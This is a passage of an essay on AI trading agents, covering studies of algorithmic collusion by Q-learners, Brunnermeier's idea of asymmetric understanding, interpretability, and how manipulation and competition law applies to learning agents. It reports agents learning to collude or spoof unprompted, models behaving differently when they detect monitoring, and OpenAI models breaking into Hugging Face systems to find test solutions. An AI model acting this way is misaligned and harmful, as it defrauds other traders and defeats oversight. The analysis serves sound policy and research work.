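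In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn ran a similar test by taking pricing algorithms that had learned to collude and matching them with unfamiliar rivals. The collusion consistently broke down. It held up better when the algorithms had fewer strategies to choose from, because they could not adapt as closely to one opponent. Trading programs may behave differently, but this is the most direct evidence on the question, and it favours the sceptics. Firms that buy the same program from one vendor would be an exception, since its copies could have trained together.

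The high profits persisted across what Dou and colleagues considered a reasonable range of settings. They varied the learning rate and how quickly the programs cut back on random choices, gave the two programs different learning rates, and replaced the market maker with another Q-learner. Different kinds of learners have produced similar results. In the 2024 execution game, two neural-network programs selling the same asset both did better than they would have under competition.

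The 15 order sizes ran from slightly below the cartel's amount to slightly above the competitive one. Under the study's formulas, two programs that picked from these sizes at random would score about 0.68, so a score of 0.75 is weak evidence of collusion by itself. The learned punishments and the score's fall to zero when the programs couldn't see the last price are better evidence, because random choices would produce neither.

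This weakens the result in the noisy market much more, since there were no punishments there. A program that learned almost nothing might score nearly as well as one with a systematic bias against large orders. The steady rise in the score as noise increases is some evidence of a bias, but the score would also move towards that of random play if the programs learned less and less.

Poor learning could still persist in a real market if a firm gained very little by correcting it. If two speculators with a score of 0.75 each buy about 146 units, one of them could raise its profit from about 60.8 to 62.7, or 3 percent, by switching to its best order. In the noisy market, chance typically changes the profit on such a trade by 29. With a learning rate of 0.01, the program's estimate is effectively an average of about 200 recent results, which leaves an error of around 2. That error is about as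 large as the gain, so the program can't reliably detect the gain. A human analyst with records of several thousand comparable trades could, and a firm that employed one would have a reason to fix the program.

New entrants also threaten collusion. In the simulations, the score fell as the number of speculators rose towards nine, although in the quiet market the decline began only at four speculators. If the incumbents colluded through a price trigger, a newcomer's orders would keep setting off punishments, and the market would become competitive. If their collusion came from a learning bias, they wouldn't react, and the newcomer would take part of their profit.

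But entry isn't easy in every market. The speculators in the model know the asset's value exactly, and a real entrant would need expensive data and skill to match them. Some markets also already have small groups of firms that compete repeatedly, such as the six firms that won most of the races in Aquilina's London data. For collusion, the number of firms that trade on the same information matters more than the number of traders in the market.

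Records of real trades can't yet show whether trading agents collude because, as Goldstein notes, researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. The best place to look for collusion would be a market with low competition, stable participants and little noise. The study came out without peer review in July 2025, when the *American Economic Review* was asking for a revised version.

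### Does it matter whether the agents know?

Goldstein offers a general reason to trust these experiments. Economists who study people in a laboratory worry about external validity, or whether their results hold elsewhere. People may act differently in an experiment than outside it because they know that someone is watching or because the stakes are low. Goldstein argues that such concerns are unlikely to arise with AI agents, "as they do not know the difference between the two". In his slides for the same talk, Goldstein (2026) more cautiously calls the experiments "less subject" to these concerns.

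A Q-learner would learn the same way in a real market as in an experiment if the situations and rewards were exactly the same. Its table has entries for prices, values and orders, but none for whether it is in an experiment.

The difficulty is the "if", because external validity also depends on whether the experiment resembles the real setting. This may matter more for a Q-learner than for a person. People bring habits and knowledge into the laboratory that they also have outside it, while a Q-learner starts with a table of numbers and everything it does comes from the rewards it has received. Goldstein's own research shows the effect of the setting, since changing the amount of noise replaced one mechanism with another and hiding the last price removed collusion entirely.

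Even the narrow claim doesn't extend to language-model agents. The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, distinguishes them from Q-learning traders, which maximise an explicit objective. A language model learns about the world from human writing, and its instructions and tools shape what it does. Brunnermeier cites controlled tests in which some models changed their behaviour when cues suggested they were being monitored. He adds that the tests don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

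A language model could therefore avoid colluding in an experiment that it recognises and still collude when it trades for a client. An experiment could also overstate collusion, because a prompt that describes two firms, a payoff table and repeated rounds resembles a textbook exercise on the subject. A model may give the textbook's answer even though it would never do so when faced with the news, limits and client instructions of a real trading desk.

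Researchers can check for this by disguising the experiment and comparing the results. Anand and colleagues tried a simple version, removing all mention of funds and shares. The new wording changed some of the language models' choices, but it would not have affected a Q-learner, which doesn't read a description of the experiment.

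## Trading agents that people cannot interpret

Dou and colleagues could work out how their simulated traders came to collude because they had built the programs and could read every entry in their tables. Participants in a real market can't inspect one another's programs, and if an agent runs on a neural network, even its owner has no table to read. In August 2026, at the central bankers' annual symposium in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, Brunnermeier argued that such agents add a new friction to finance, beyond the familiar one that some people know more than others. He calls it asymmetric understanding, because one side can understand the other but not the reverse.

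### From unequal information to unequal understanding

Two traders may disagree about whether the central bank will raise interest rates next month because they have seen different data. In Brunnermeier's terms, they have unequal information but a shared understanding, since both know what a rise is and how it would affect bond prices. Either could therefore use the other's data. Audits and disclosure rules also work by passing facts between people who already share the concepts.

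He defines understanding relative to a question. A person or machine has some picture of how the world works, and that picture amounts to understanding if more correct detail about what lies underneath wouldn't change the answer. With *M* for the picture, *M′* for any correct and more detailed version, and *i* for any change in circumstances that the question covers, the condition is

|answer(M, i) − answer(M′, i)| ≤ ε

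where ε is the error that the question allows. Suppose a trader expects bond prices to fall by 1 percent after a quarter-point rate rise, and can tolerate an error of 0.2. If a full account of every program in the market would give 1.1 percent, she understands the reaction without knowing anything about the programs. If it would give 4 percent in a crisis, and her question covers crises, she doesn't. Nobody can prove conclusively that they understand something in this sense, because a better account might still overturn the answer.

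People can understand something without knowing much about how it works. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but scientists didn't explain how it works until 1971. The explanation didn't change how doctors prescribed it, because they had already learned what mattered to patients from clinical experience.

Understanding between two parties is asymmetric when one understands how the other will respond, but the other's best understanding of the first is systematically wrong. Brunnermeier illustrates this with the March 2016 match between Lee Sedol, a Korean champion of the board game Go, and AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind. Professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake. The asymmetry disappeared when they later worked out why the move was strong.

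The example doesn't quite fit the definition. Move 37 shows that AlphaGo evaluated the board better than the experts did, but not that it could predict Lee's responses. Lee won the fourth game after an unexpected move that AlphaGo handled badly.

Brunnermeier's argument depends on three premises. The first is that people cannot translate the agent's decision rule into their own concepts, since otherwise they could learn it. The second is that the agent anticipates people well, since otherwise neither side would understand the other. The third is that the agent adapts. If it didn't, people could rely on its record, as they relied on aspirin's before they knew how the drug worked.

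### Can people translate an agent's decision rule?

Engineers can record every number inside a neural network as it makes a decision, but they usually can't turn that record into a reliable explanation. A bank may be able to tell a rejected loan applicant that less debt would have changed the result, without knowing how the network reached its decision. Engineers can also ask a language model for its reasons, but its answer is another output and may not describe what produced the decision.

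Brunnermeier opens his paper with a strong version of this premise, that people cannot interpret the agent's rule "even in principle". His definition requires only that nobody has an adequate translation of the rule in practice, and the evidence favours this weaker version.

Chess provides the best test of the stronger one. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for new ideas inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess without human games. They searched its internal activity for patterns that led to a plan. They kept the patterns that another program could learn from and that contained something absent from human games, then turned them into puzzles. Four top grandmasters were better at finding AlphaZero's moves after seeing its solutions to some of the puzzles. Schut and colleagues concluded that the knowledge was "ultimately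 not beyond human grasp".

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts were among the best players in the world, the rules of chess never change, and AlphaZero gained nothing by being hard to interpret. None of these conditions holds for a supervisor studying a trading agent. Still, the grandmasters learned some of the machine's concepts from examples, so it is hard to argue that such concepts are untranslatable in principle.

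Work on financial models is at an earlier stage. In the Atlanta Fed panel discussion *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), Hariom Tatsat of Barclays described how he and his colleagues found features related to credit risk inside a language model and amplified them. The model's judgements of financial sentiment then came closer to people's, with no change to its instructions or training. This shows that researchers can locate and adjust some concepts in a model, but explaining a whole trade would take much more. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which an owner or a supervisor might have but the trader on the other side of the deal would not.

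People are also hard to interpret. In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, the University of Chicago economist Raghuram Rajan asked whether people are any easier to explain than AI, or any less likely to pursue the wrong goals. Brunnermeier mentions Nick Leeson, the trader whose hidden losses brought down Barings Bank in 1995. But Leeson's motives made sense once his employers found out what he had done, and other banks then knew what to look for.

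Rajan also pointed out that financial firms already use capital, collateral and margins to protect themselves from things they can't explain. A lender that holds $10 of collateral against a $100 position can absorb a 10 percent fall whether a person or a neural network chose the position. But lenders set that amount by looking at how far prices have fallen before, so the collateral may be too small if that record doesn't reflect how far prices could fall.

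### Who can predict whom?

Language models are trained on vast amounts of human writing, including central bankers' speeches and the minutes of their meetings. Brunnermeier cites a study by Kazinnik and Tara Sinclair that used language models to simulate the committee that sets US interest rates, which could help traders predict its decisions. But he gives no evidence that any trading agent predicts people better than other people do. Such an agent should make money, yet most of the language models in the Alpha Arena contest lost heavily, although that contest is weak evidence about the agents of 2026.

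If people and an agent can't predict each other, there is no asymmetry between them. Brunnermeier accepts this, writing that an erratic black box "understands nothing" and that two AI traders that can't read each other are not an example of asymmetry. Much of the available evidence seems to show only that people can't predict the agents. Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, told the Atlanta Fed panel about an experiment in which algorithms learned to set prices for an asset and usually stopped short of competitive ones. He and his colleagues could easily describe what the algorithms did, but found it very hard to predict or explain. That is a problem for a regulator who wants to know how a new rule would work. But algorithms that only learn which prices are profitable don't need to understand the regulator.

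The language models that Anand and colleagues tested couldn't predict even copies of themselves when the right choice depended on what the others would do. When agents can't predict each other, they can destabilise a market, but that doesn't help an agent outwit anyone.

Rajan asked whether the contest is between people and AI, or between people with AI on both sides. A central bank can use a language model too, perhaps the same one its counterparties use. *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, from the newsletter klementoninvesting, describes a simulation in which Andrew Lo of MIT and colleagues gave seven language models 64 scenarios that varied a share's valuation, recent price changes and analysts' opinions. More capable models changed their answers less from one scenario to another. If that holds for real trading, better models will be easier to predict in one respect, although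 a firm's private data and instructions could still change what its agent does.

Supervisors could also use AI to check AI. Suppose one checking program misses a hidden risk 20 percent of the time. Five checkers that err independently would all miss it about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵ = 0.00032), but five copies of one checker would still miss it 20 percent of the time because they would all make the same mistake. Brunnermeier warns of such shared mistakes and adds that someone still has to judge whether the checkers are reliable. AI tools may therefore help supervisors find hidden risks if the tools differ from one another and from the agents they check.

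### When a good record isn't enough

Doctors could trust aspirin without understanding its mechanism because the drug stayed the same and could not influence the trials. A trading agent may change with every update, new instruction or shift in the market, and it may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Brunnermeier argues that approval of an agent, unlike approval of a drug, loses value with each update.

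An agent's track record can mislead even if the agent never changes. In one of his examples, a system learns to trade during a decades-long fall in interest rates. Its designers reward it for good returns relative to risk, and it learns to hold long-term bonds, which rise in price as rates fall. During training, nobody can tell it apart from a system that judges each trade on its merits, but it keeps buying bonds when rates start to rise.

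Past behaviour is a poor guide to how people will act under a new policy, because they adjust to it. Economists, following Robert Lucas's critique of economic forecasting, usually deal with this by modelling people's goals and constraints, which they assume the policy won't change. Brunnermeier thinks that AI agents will adjust faster and more thoroughly than people, and that economists can't model them this way because they can't read the agents' goals.

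An AI trading agent is easier to test repeatedly than a human trader. A firm can freeze the agent and run the same copy through a million simulated crises, whereas a human remembers the last test and gets tired. This testing protects well against surprises from a single frozen agent, but less well in a market where the other agents keep changing, because the tests can't include situations that those agents have yet to create.

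### Prices that are harder to read

People learn from prices. If a company's shares jump, its suppliers may infer that somebody has good news, even if they never learn what it is. They need some idea of how traders turn news into orders to draw this inference. Mathematically, the market is a function from information to price, and reading the price means running the function backwards.

If traders usually push a price halfway towards the value their information implies, a $2 rise suggests news worth $4 per share. But if an observer can't tell whether the agents behind the rise push the price halfway, push it all the way or only react to one another's orders, the same $2 could mean news worth $4, $2 or nothing. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, collusion made prices contain less of what the speculators knew. When people can't interpret the agents, the price may contain just as much information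 as it otherwise would, but people can't extract it.

Brunnermeier expects some investors to trade less as a result, or to move to markets without AI traders. Passive investors, who hold an index instead of researching companies, would benefit less from relying on prices that others set.

However, people already learn from prices in large markets without knowing the rule behind each order. They rely on average relationships, as doctors relied on aspirin's average effects before they knew how it worked. Brunnermeier doubts that a market of AI agents would have such simple averages, because the agents differ, adapt and can't interpret one another. Whether he is right depends partly on how similar the agents' mistakes are, because mistakes mostly cancel out across thousands of traders only if they are independent.

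Rajan argued that differences between models should make coordination less likely. He asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary Had a Little Lamb" more elegantly and got three quite different verses. But valuing a share comes closer to having a right answer than rewriting a nursery rhyme does, so the models' valuations might differ less than their verses did.

### Buying during a fall that nobody can explain

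Prices stop falling when someone is willing to buy, and people are more willing to buy if they think the fall is a mistake. Suppose a share that a trader valued at $50 drops to $46 for no obvious reason. She thinks either the fall is a mistake and the share is still worth $50, or it is worth only $30 because of news she hasn't seen. If she puts the chance of a mistake at 90 percent, the share is worth $48 to her on average, and she buys. If she can't tell what the selling programs are responding to and puts the chance at 70 percent, it is worth $44 to her, and she doesn't buy.

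Even a trader who is sure that the price is too low may hesitate to buy if she has to show a profit soon, because the agents could push the price down further before it recovers. Brunnermeier concludes that people would absorb fewer shocks and might amplify them instead. With fewer buyers, the amplification factor would rise.

This mechanism is plausible because banks pulled back from the Treasury market in this way in October 2014, with no known involvement of learning agents. So AI could make an existing kind of hesitation more common.

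Rajan asked whether AI might instead keep supplying liquidity while people panic. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and MIT research fellow, described an experiment on this to the Atlanta Fed panel. His team gave language models lightly disguised versions of seven major financial episodes, from the Great Depression to recent scares over interest rates. The models tended to overreact to trivial events and to treat serious crises as if they would work out. Agents like these might keep buying in a crash. That would help if the cause was panic, but if the cause was a real collapse in value, they could suffer large losses and then have to sell. Kedrosky called the work "purely experimental" and gave no figures for how often the models erred.

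### Central banks and the markets they face

A central bank sets a short-term interest rate, but mortgages and business investment depend more on longer-term rates, which reflect what traders expect the bank to do next. The bank therefore usually wants traders to predict its decisions correctly. It also studies market prices to learn what traders know, but those prices already include the traders' guesses about the bank.

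Brunnermeier thinks AI would make this relationship lopsided. Agents could study everything the bank has ever published, while the bank would know less and less about what drives prices. It couldn't separate news about the economy from the market's response to the bank itself without knowing how the agents interpret its statements.

A central bank's predictability does no harm when trading agents want the same outcome as the bank. An agent that correctly anticipates a rate rise, for example, may help it take effect. Predictability becomes dangerous when their interests conflict. If funds expect the bank to rescue the market, they may borrow so much that the bank can't raise rates without causing a crisis. Brunnermeier suggests that agents could set such a trap deliberately, and that the bank might recognise it only afterwards, as commentators did with AlphaGo's move 37.

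Funds and banks have long taken excessive risks in the hope of a rescue, so AI would change the problem only if it made them much better at betting on one. Danielsson and Uthemann note that past crises are a poor guide to a central bank's next response, which is a reason to doubt that AI could do this. Brunnermeier, however, expects agents to infer even the rules that a central bank keeps hidden. He thinks only genuinely random choices within announced limits would stay unpredictable.

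He also sees a case for central banks to explain themselves less. That would do considerable harm if the threat never materialises, because many people credit clearer communication with calmer and more efficient markets, according to Reuters' *At Jackson Hole, global central bankers glimpse dystopian AI future* (2026). Another of his ideas is to hold separate press conferences for people and for machines, though he says this would help only partly.

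### What would count as evidence

Brunnermeier calls his policy analysis speculative and says that AI's advantages for finance probably outweigh the risks. He offers no market data showing the effect. Saphir reported for Reuters that central bankers at the symposium were, for now, more concerned with more immediate and practical questions.

He calls for a measure of the gap between what AI and society understand. A two-way forecasting test could provide one. Researchers would announce a surprise, such as a rate rise or a new trading rule, and ask people to forecast how the agents will trade and the agents to forecast how people will. Suppose a guess based on past averages has an error of 100. If people's forecasts have an error of 90 and the agents' forecasts 40, understanding is asymmetric. If both have an error of 90, neither side understands the other well. The surprises would have to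 include policies new to both sides, since forecasts that work only under the old policy don't meet his definition.

Researchers could then give people the best available explanation of the agents' rules and repeat the test. If the error fell from 90 to 50, the lack of an explanation had caused a large part of it. If it stayed at 90, either the explanation was poor or the agents were erratic.

Researchers can't measure the effect on real markets because they lack records showing which trades came from AI agents. With such records, they could test whether people buy less after a fall caused by agents than after an equal fall caused by people. They could also test whether prices in markets with more agents have become worse at predicting company profits. If neither difference appeared once agents made up a large share of trading, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

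### Why slower trading wouldn't solve it

An agent that traded only once a week could still be hard to interpret. Lee and AlphaGo played at a human pace, and the commentators misjudged move 37 even though they had time to discuss each move before the next. A program that applies three fixed rules within microseconds is too fast for anyone to react to, but its trades are easy to explain afterwards.

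To isolate this effect, researchers would have to compare two markets with the same delays, one where people can read the agents' rules and one where they cannot. Slowing both markets down would test the effect of speed instead.

A pause in trading can help even before people know why prices fell, as the pause in E-mini trading in May 2010 may have done. But if buyers stay away because they can't tell what the agents are responding to, they may have the same doubts when trading resumes.

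## Intent and liability when a machine chooses the trade

If nobody can tell why an agent traded, a court will struggle to decide whether the trade was manipulative, because much of market law depends on the trader's intent. Hall (2026), in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, argues that securities laws often assume an identifiable person who made a decision, formed an intent and stayed in control of what followed. The attack in the title happened in July, when OpenAI's models broke into some systems at the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the solutions to a security test. OpenAI had meant to keep the models off the internet. The incident did not involve trading, but it is an example of agents doing serious harm that their owner had not planned.

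Legislators had good reason to rely on intent, since it may be the only difference between a spoofer's cancelled orders and a market maker's. Investigators can often prove a person's intent from messages or testimony. Michael Coscia's programmer told the jury that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy". But a learning agent can find the same strategy without being asked to.

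Wellman examined this problem in *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?* with the computer scientist Megan Shearer and the legal scholars Gabriel Rauterberg and Michael Barr, who taught law at Michigan before joining the Federal Reserve. They argue that a firm can give an algorithm a lawful goal, such as profit, and the algorithm can find that manipulation is the best way to reach it. Other traders lose as much as if a person had planned it, but no person has the intent the law requires. This is the "AI loophole" Wellman described to the Senate.

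The simulations of benchmark manipulation, which three of the four ran, support the factual part of the argument, but the legal part is right about some rules and wrong about others.

### What an authority has to prove

| Rule | State of mind | Effect on the market |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on spoofing | Intent to cancel the order before it trades | None required |
| US price manipulation in futures | Intent to create an artificial price | An artificial price that the trader caused |
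| US fraud-based manipulation | Intent or recklessness | None required, but there must be a deceptive scheme |
| EU and UK market abuse rules | None in the text of the rule | A false signal or an artificial price, or the likelihood of one |
| EU and UK criminal manipulation | Intent | Much the same as above |
| Price-fixing in the US, EU and UK | An agreement or, in Europe, at least some knowing coordination | Usually none required |

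The American spoofing ban has the strictest intent requirement. In 2013 guidance, the CFTC took the view that recklessness isn't enough to violate it. The CFTC's rule on fraud-based manipulation, adopted after the Dodd-Frank Act, is broader and prohibits the "intentional or reckless use" of a manipulative device, according to Foley & Lardner's *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case* (2026). To find recklessness, US courts generally require an extreme departure from ordinary care, with a danger that the person knew about or that was too obvious to miss.

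Most American courts also accept recklessness under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, the main law against fraud in shares. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) considers how prosecutors might apply that section and the wire fraud statute to AI trading. It identifies proving intent as a central difficulty when an algorithm develops a manipulative pattern on its own.

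An agent can also move prices with real trades, as simulated agents did when they learned to push a price up and then sell. All its orders are executed, so there is no fake order to cite as evidence of manipulation. *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* (Fox, Glosten and colleagues, 2018) reports that US federal courts are sharply split on whether trading alone can ever be illegal manipulation.

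The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which Britain copied into its own law when it left the EU, starts with an order's effect. An order is manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The regulation expressly covers cancelled orders and algorithmic strategies. A trader has a narrow defence if they can show both a legitimate reason and that the trade followed a practice the regulator had formally accepted.

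Intent matters again when the penalty is prison. It can also matter under national law, since each EU country imposes its own penalties. Germany, for example, fines market manipulation only if it was intentional or grossly careless.

### One agent under American rules

In a hypothetical case, a futures firm deploys an agent rewarded only for profit. The agent learns to place large sell orders, buy at the lower price that follows, and then cancel the sell orders. In three months it cancels 99 percent of its 40,000 large orders and makes $3 million this way. The firm has tested whether the agent might lose too much money, but not whether it might mislead anyone, and no employee knows what it is doing.

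A spoofing charge would probably fail because, although the pattern fits, the CFTC would need to show that somebody intended the cancellations. No court is known to have treated a program's learned strategy as the intent of the firm that runs it, though one could argue that the agent intended the cancellations, since they were part of its strategy. A futures firm is responsible for what people do on its behalf, but no person here did anything that amounts to spoofing.

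Recklessness is a better ground, and it depends on what the firm knew and when. In 2010 a firm could have said that nobody had warned it. By 2026, published experiments have shown that agents rewarded only for profit can learn to spoof, so the danger is harder to call unforeseeable. A few academic papers may not make the danger obvious to every firm, but a warning from the exchange would. If the exchange warned the firm after one month and the firm left the agent running, the firm would have known about the danger for the other two months. Such a warning is realistic, because in the case Foley & Lardner describe, the exchange spotted the suspicious trades, investigated them and referred them to the CFTC.

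The CFTC could also accuse the firm of poor supervision, which requires no proof that anyone meant to manipulate the market. *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price* (Scopino, 2016) has a section on these claims, which fall under Regulation 166.3. The regulation covers only firms registered with the CFTC, and some firms that trade only their own money aren't registered.

A regulator can penalize a trading firm without proving intent. Knight Capital paid the SEC $12 million for inadequate controls, although nobody suggested that it had meant to buy billions of dollars of unwanted shares.

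### The same agent in Europe

In Paris or London, the firm would find it much harder to defend itself. Thousands of large orders cancelled just after a small trade on the other side are likely to mislead, whatever anyone intended. EU law requires each country to set its maximum fine on companies for manipulation at €15 million or 15 percent of annual turnover, or higher. A criminal case would still fail unless somebody at the firm had known about the manipulation.

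The AI loophole in the definition of manipulation is therefore mainly an American problem. But Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, finds significant gaps in the European rules. He distinguishes cases in which AI is the victim of manipulation, causes unintended harm, as older algorithms did, serves a person who wants to manipulate, or learns to manipulate by itself. He argues that liability for autonomous misconduct is uncertain because the usual tests of causation, negligence and intent work badly with an opaque system that keeps learning. Countries also interpret and enforce the rules differently.

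He also identifies a weakness in detection. European supervisors depend on exchanges to report suspicious trading, and no one watches all the markets together. An agent could place fake orders on one exchange and profit on another, and each exchange might see only half the pattern.

*AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime* states that the market bears the cost of manipulation when the wrongdoer doesn't. If a firm gains €3 million from its agent's manipulation and has a one in ten chance of having to repay it along with a €15 million fine, the expected penalty is €1.8 million, so the firm comes out ahead on average. A firm that doesn't know about the manipulation can't make this calculation, but it does decide how much to spend on looking for manipulation, and a small expected penalty gives it little reason to spend much.

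Liability is less clear for insider dealing than for manipulation. A bank's AI agent might read a confidential memo about a merger and buy shares in the target. European law prohibits people who possess inside information from trading on it. In *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation*, Poelzig and Dittrich (2025) find it uncertain when such information counts as the bank's and who is responsible for the trade.

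### Developer, supplier, manager or customer

The deploying firm is the most likely defendant everywhere, because it places the orders, keeps the profit and can switch the agent off. Parties further removed from the trading are harder to hold liable.

US prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, a developer whose company had written software for Navinder Sarao, with helping Sarao spoof. In 2019 the judge threw out the conspiracy charge, the jury couldn't agree on the rest, and the prosecutors dropped the case. Thakkar had built a specific function at the request of Sarao, who was later convicted. A developer who built a general learning program and never discussed cancelled orders with anyone would face much less legal risk.

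A company that supplies the underlying language model is even further from the trade, since it doesn't choose the agent's goal or see the order book. The EU's updated product liability law applies to software from December 2026, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for trading losses.

Senior managers are more exposed in Britain than in the United States. Under the UK's senior managers regime, a firm must record which senior person is responsible for each part of its business. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the FCA can penalise that person for failing to take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take, even if it can't show that she knew about the breach. In the example, the head of trading approved the agent without asking whether it might mislead other traders, and would have trouble defending that. If she had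 commissioned careful tests and the agent had passed them, she would probably be safe. Under American futures law, the CFTC can hold a manager liable for violations by a firm she controls only if it proves that she acted in bad faith or knowingly brought the violation about.

Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull introduced AI trading agents for retail customers in 2026, and their terms place the risk of bad trades on the customer, according to Boston 25 News' *What happens to your money*. Robinhood states in its terms that it doesn't control, supervise or audit the agents that customers connect. The same article describes Lobstar Wilde, an agent that an OpenAI employee gave $50,000 and told to "make no mistakes". Within three days, it tried to send a stranger a small tip and instead sent everything it had, by its own estimate about a quarter of a million dollars.

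Such terms determine whether the customer or the platform bears a loss, but they don't bind a regulator. If a customer's agent spoofed, regulators could treat the customer as the manipulator under European rules, even though a person trading from home has no compliance department and may not know what spoofing is.

### When no one agreed to collude

The law leaves a wider gap for collusion than for manipulation, because even European law requires more than an effect on the market to establish collusion. Competition law generally allows rivals to watch and adapt to one another's behaviour, even if prices end up higher. It prohibits agreements and, in Europe, looser forms of knowing coordination. The Q-learners in Dou and colleagues' quiet market made no agreement and did not knowingly coordinate. Each adapted to past prices, which is lawful for a person.

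Market abuse rules don't help much either. The programs colluded by trading less. They placed no fake orders and sent no clearly false signal, and a fund has no duty to buy as much as it profitably could.

Collusion is easier to prove if the firms share a supplier. If competing funds gave their private trading plans to one vendor, and its program used them to restrain every fund's trading, a court could find an agreement running through the vendor. The US government made a similar claim about rents against the software company RealPage, which settled in November 2025. The law on such agreements would still not cover two funds that train their own agents on public prices.

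### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act does little to fill these gaps. Its heaviest duties apply to a list of "high-risk" uses, which in finance includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not trading. The European Commission can add uses, but only within areas already listed and only because of risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and a flash crash fits none of these well.

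The Act imposes duties on suppliers of general-purpose models, and a trading agent may run on such a model, but these duties concern the model itself, not the orders an agent sends. The Act also bans AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions, but this ban would be hard to extend to fake orders that mostly mislead other programs.

Trading agents therefore fall mainly under financial rules that apply equally to simple and learning programs. Azzutti recommends instead classifying AI trading systems by risk, as the AI Act does for other uses, and setting stricter requirements for the riskier ones from design to retirement.

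### Enforcement and rule-making in 2025 and 2026

In these two years, no authority appears to have publicly accused a firm of manipulation that its agent had learned, though authorities still pursue people. In May 2026, Sidney Lebental agreed to pay $200,000 and stop trading futures for a month to settle claims that he had spoofed US Treasury futures. He neither admitted nor denied the claims (Bloomberg Law, *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing*, 2026). Sullivan & Cromwell, commenting on criminal and civil actions against a fund's founder, judged that spoofing prosecutions "remain robust".

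The closest case about a firm's models is probably the SEC's case against the hedge fund manager Two Sigma, which agreed in January 2025 to pay $90 million. Its staff had known for years about weaknesses in its investment models, and one employee had changed some of the models without permission. The SEC did not have to show that Two Sigma meant to harm its clients. But the case concerned duties to clients, and a firm that trades only its own money has no clients.

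The CFTC has meanwhile narrowed its enforcement on supervision. In December 2025 it permanently dropped a case in which it had accused an energy trading firm and its chief executive of spoofing, and the firm of poor supervision (A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm* (2025)). Its staff now refer only material compliance failures for enforcement, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFTC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*. Its new head of enforcement, David Miller, announced that "the era of regulation by enforcement is over" (Yatter, Young and Federico's *New CFTC Enforcement Director Speaks on Priorities, Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026)), but he kept market manipulation and disruptive trading among his five priorities. Three months of undetected spoofing by an agent would presumably count as a material failure, but smaller lapses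 that might have given early warning may now go unpunished.

New rules specifically for trading agents have mostly not gone beyond speeches. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, promised a "grounded" approach to AI agents in finance and asked the industry for its views (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*). *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say* (Poultney, 2026) reports that four national regulators confirmed in November that organisations remain responsible for the agents they deploy and must follow existing rules. This settles who must comply, but it doesn't establish how anyone would prove intent.

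India's market regulator, SEBI, plans to go further with guidelines that would hold firms accountable for any irregularities their AI causes and require a person to take part in critical decisions. ETV Bharat's *Balancing Tech And Trust* (2026) reported in mid-November that SEBI would issue them soon.

### Proposed remedies and their costs

Courts could keep the intent requirement and infer intent from how a firm designed and tested its agent. They already do this for programs that follow fixed rules, as in Coscia's case. In a 2020 dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market price, a Singapore court similarly considered what the programmer had known. This approach works when a program does only what someone programmed it to do. With a learning agent, it gives firms a reason not to test for manipulation, because the results could be used as evidence against them.

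Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, proposes a sliding scale in which courts would apply the usual tests for intent and causation to a transparent, closely supervised program and relax them as the program became more opaque and autonomous. Firms would then gain less from not examining how their programs work, but they would struggle to predict which standard a court would apply.

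Under a duty of care, failing to test is itself an offence. If a $200,000 test would cut the chance of $10 million of harm from 10 percent to 2 percent, it prevents $800,000 of expected harm, and a firm that skips it is careless. The main drawback is that somebody has to decide which tests are good enough. An agent may also pass a reasonable test and then learn new behaviour that causes harm, in which case the firm has done its duty and other traders bear the loss.

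Under strict liability, the firm would pay for the harm however careful it had been. It would therefore have a reason to run every test worth its cost, including tests no regulator had thought of. But a strict rule still has to define harm, and too broad a definition would punish pension funds for large purchases and market makers for cancelling orders after bad news. Market makers might then offer to trade less in turbulent markets.

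Experts can disagree about whether trades were manipulative even when they have the records. In July 2025 India's securities regulator, SEBI, temporarily barred the American firm Jane Street from the country's markets, alleging that it had manipulated a share index to profit on options. Jane Street called the trades ordinary arbitrage.

Azzutti would combine several of these remedies, defining manipulation by the harm it does and adding layers of administrative and criminal liability. A regulator could then fine a firm for its agent's conduct and reserve the harshest penalties for the worst behaviour. The proposal depends heavily on whether the regulator can measure the harm, which is easier for a fake order than for a price that several agents moved together.

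Brunnermeier suggests that authorities could base liability for collusion on outcomes and reverse the burden of proof, since agents that people can't interpret leave no messages or readable intent. A firm would have to show that its unusual profits did not come from collusion. Britain once planned a similar rule for senior bank managers, who would have had to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but the government dropped it before it took effect.

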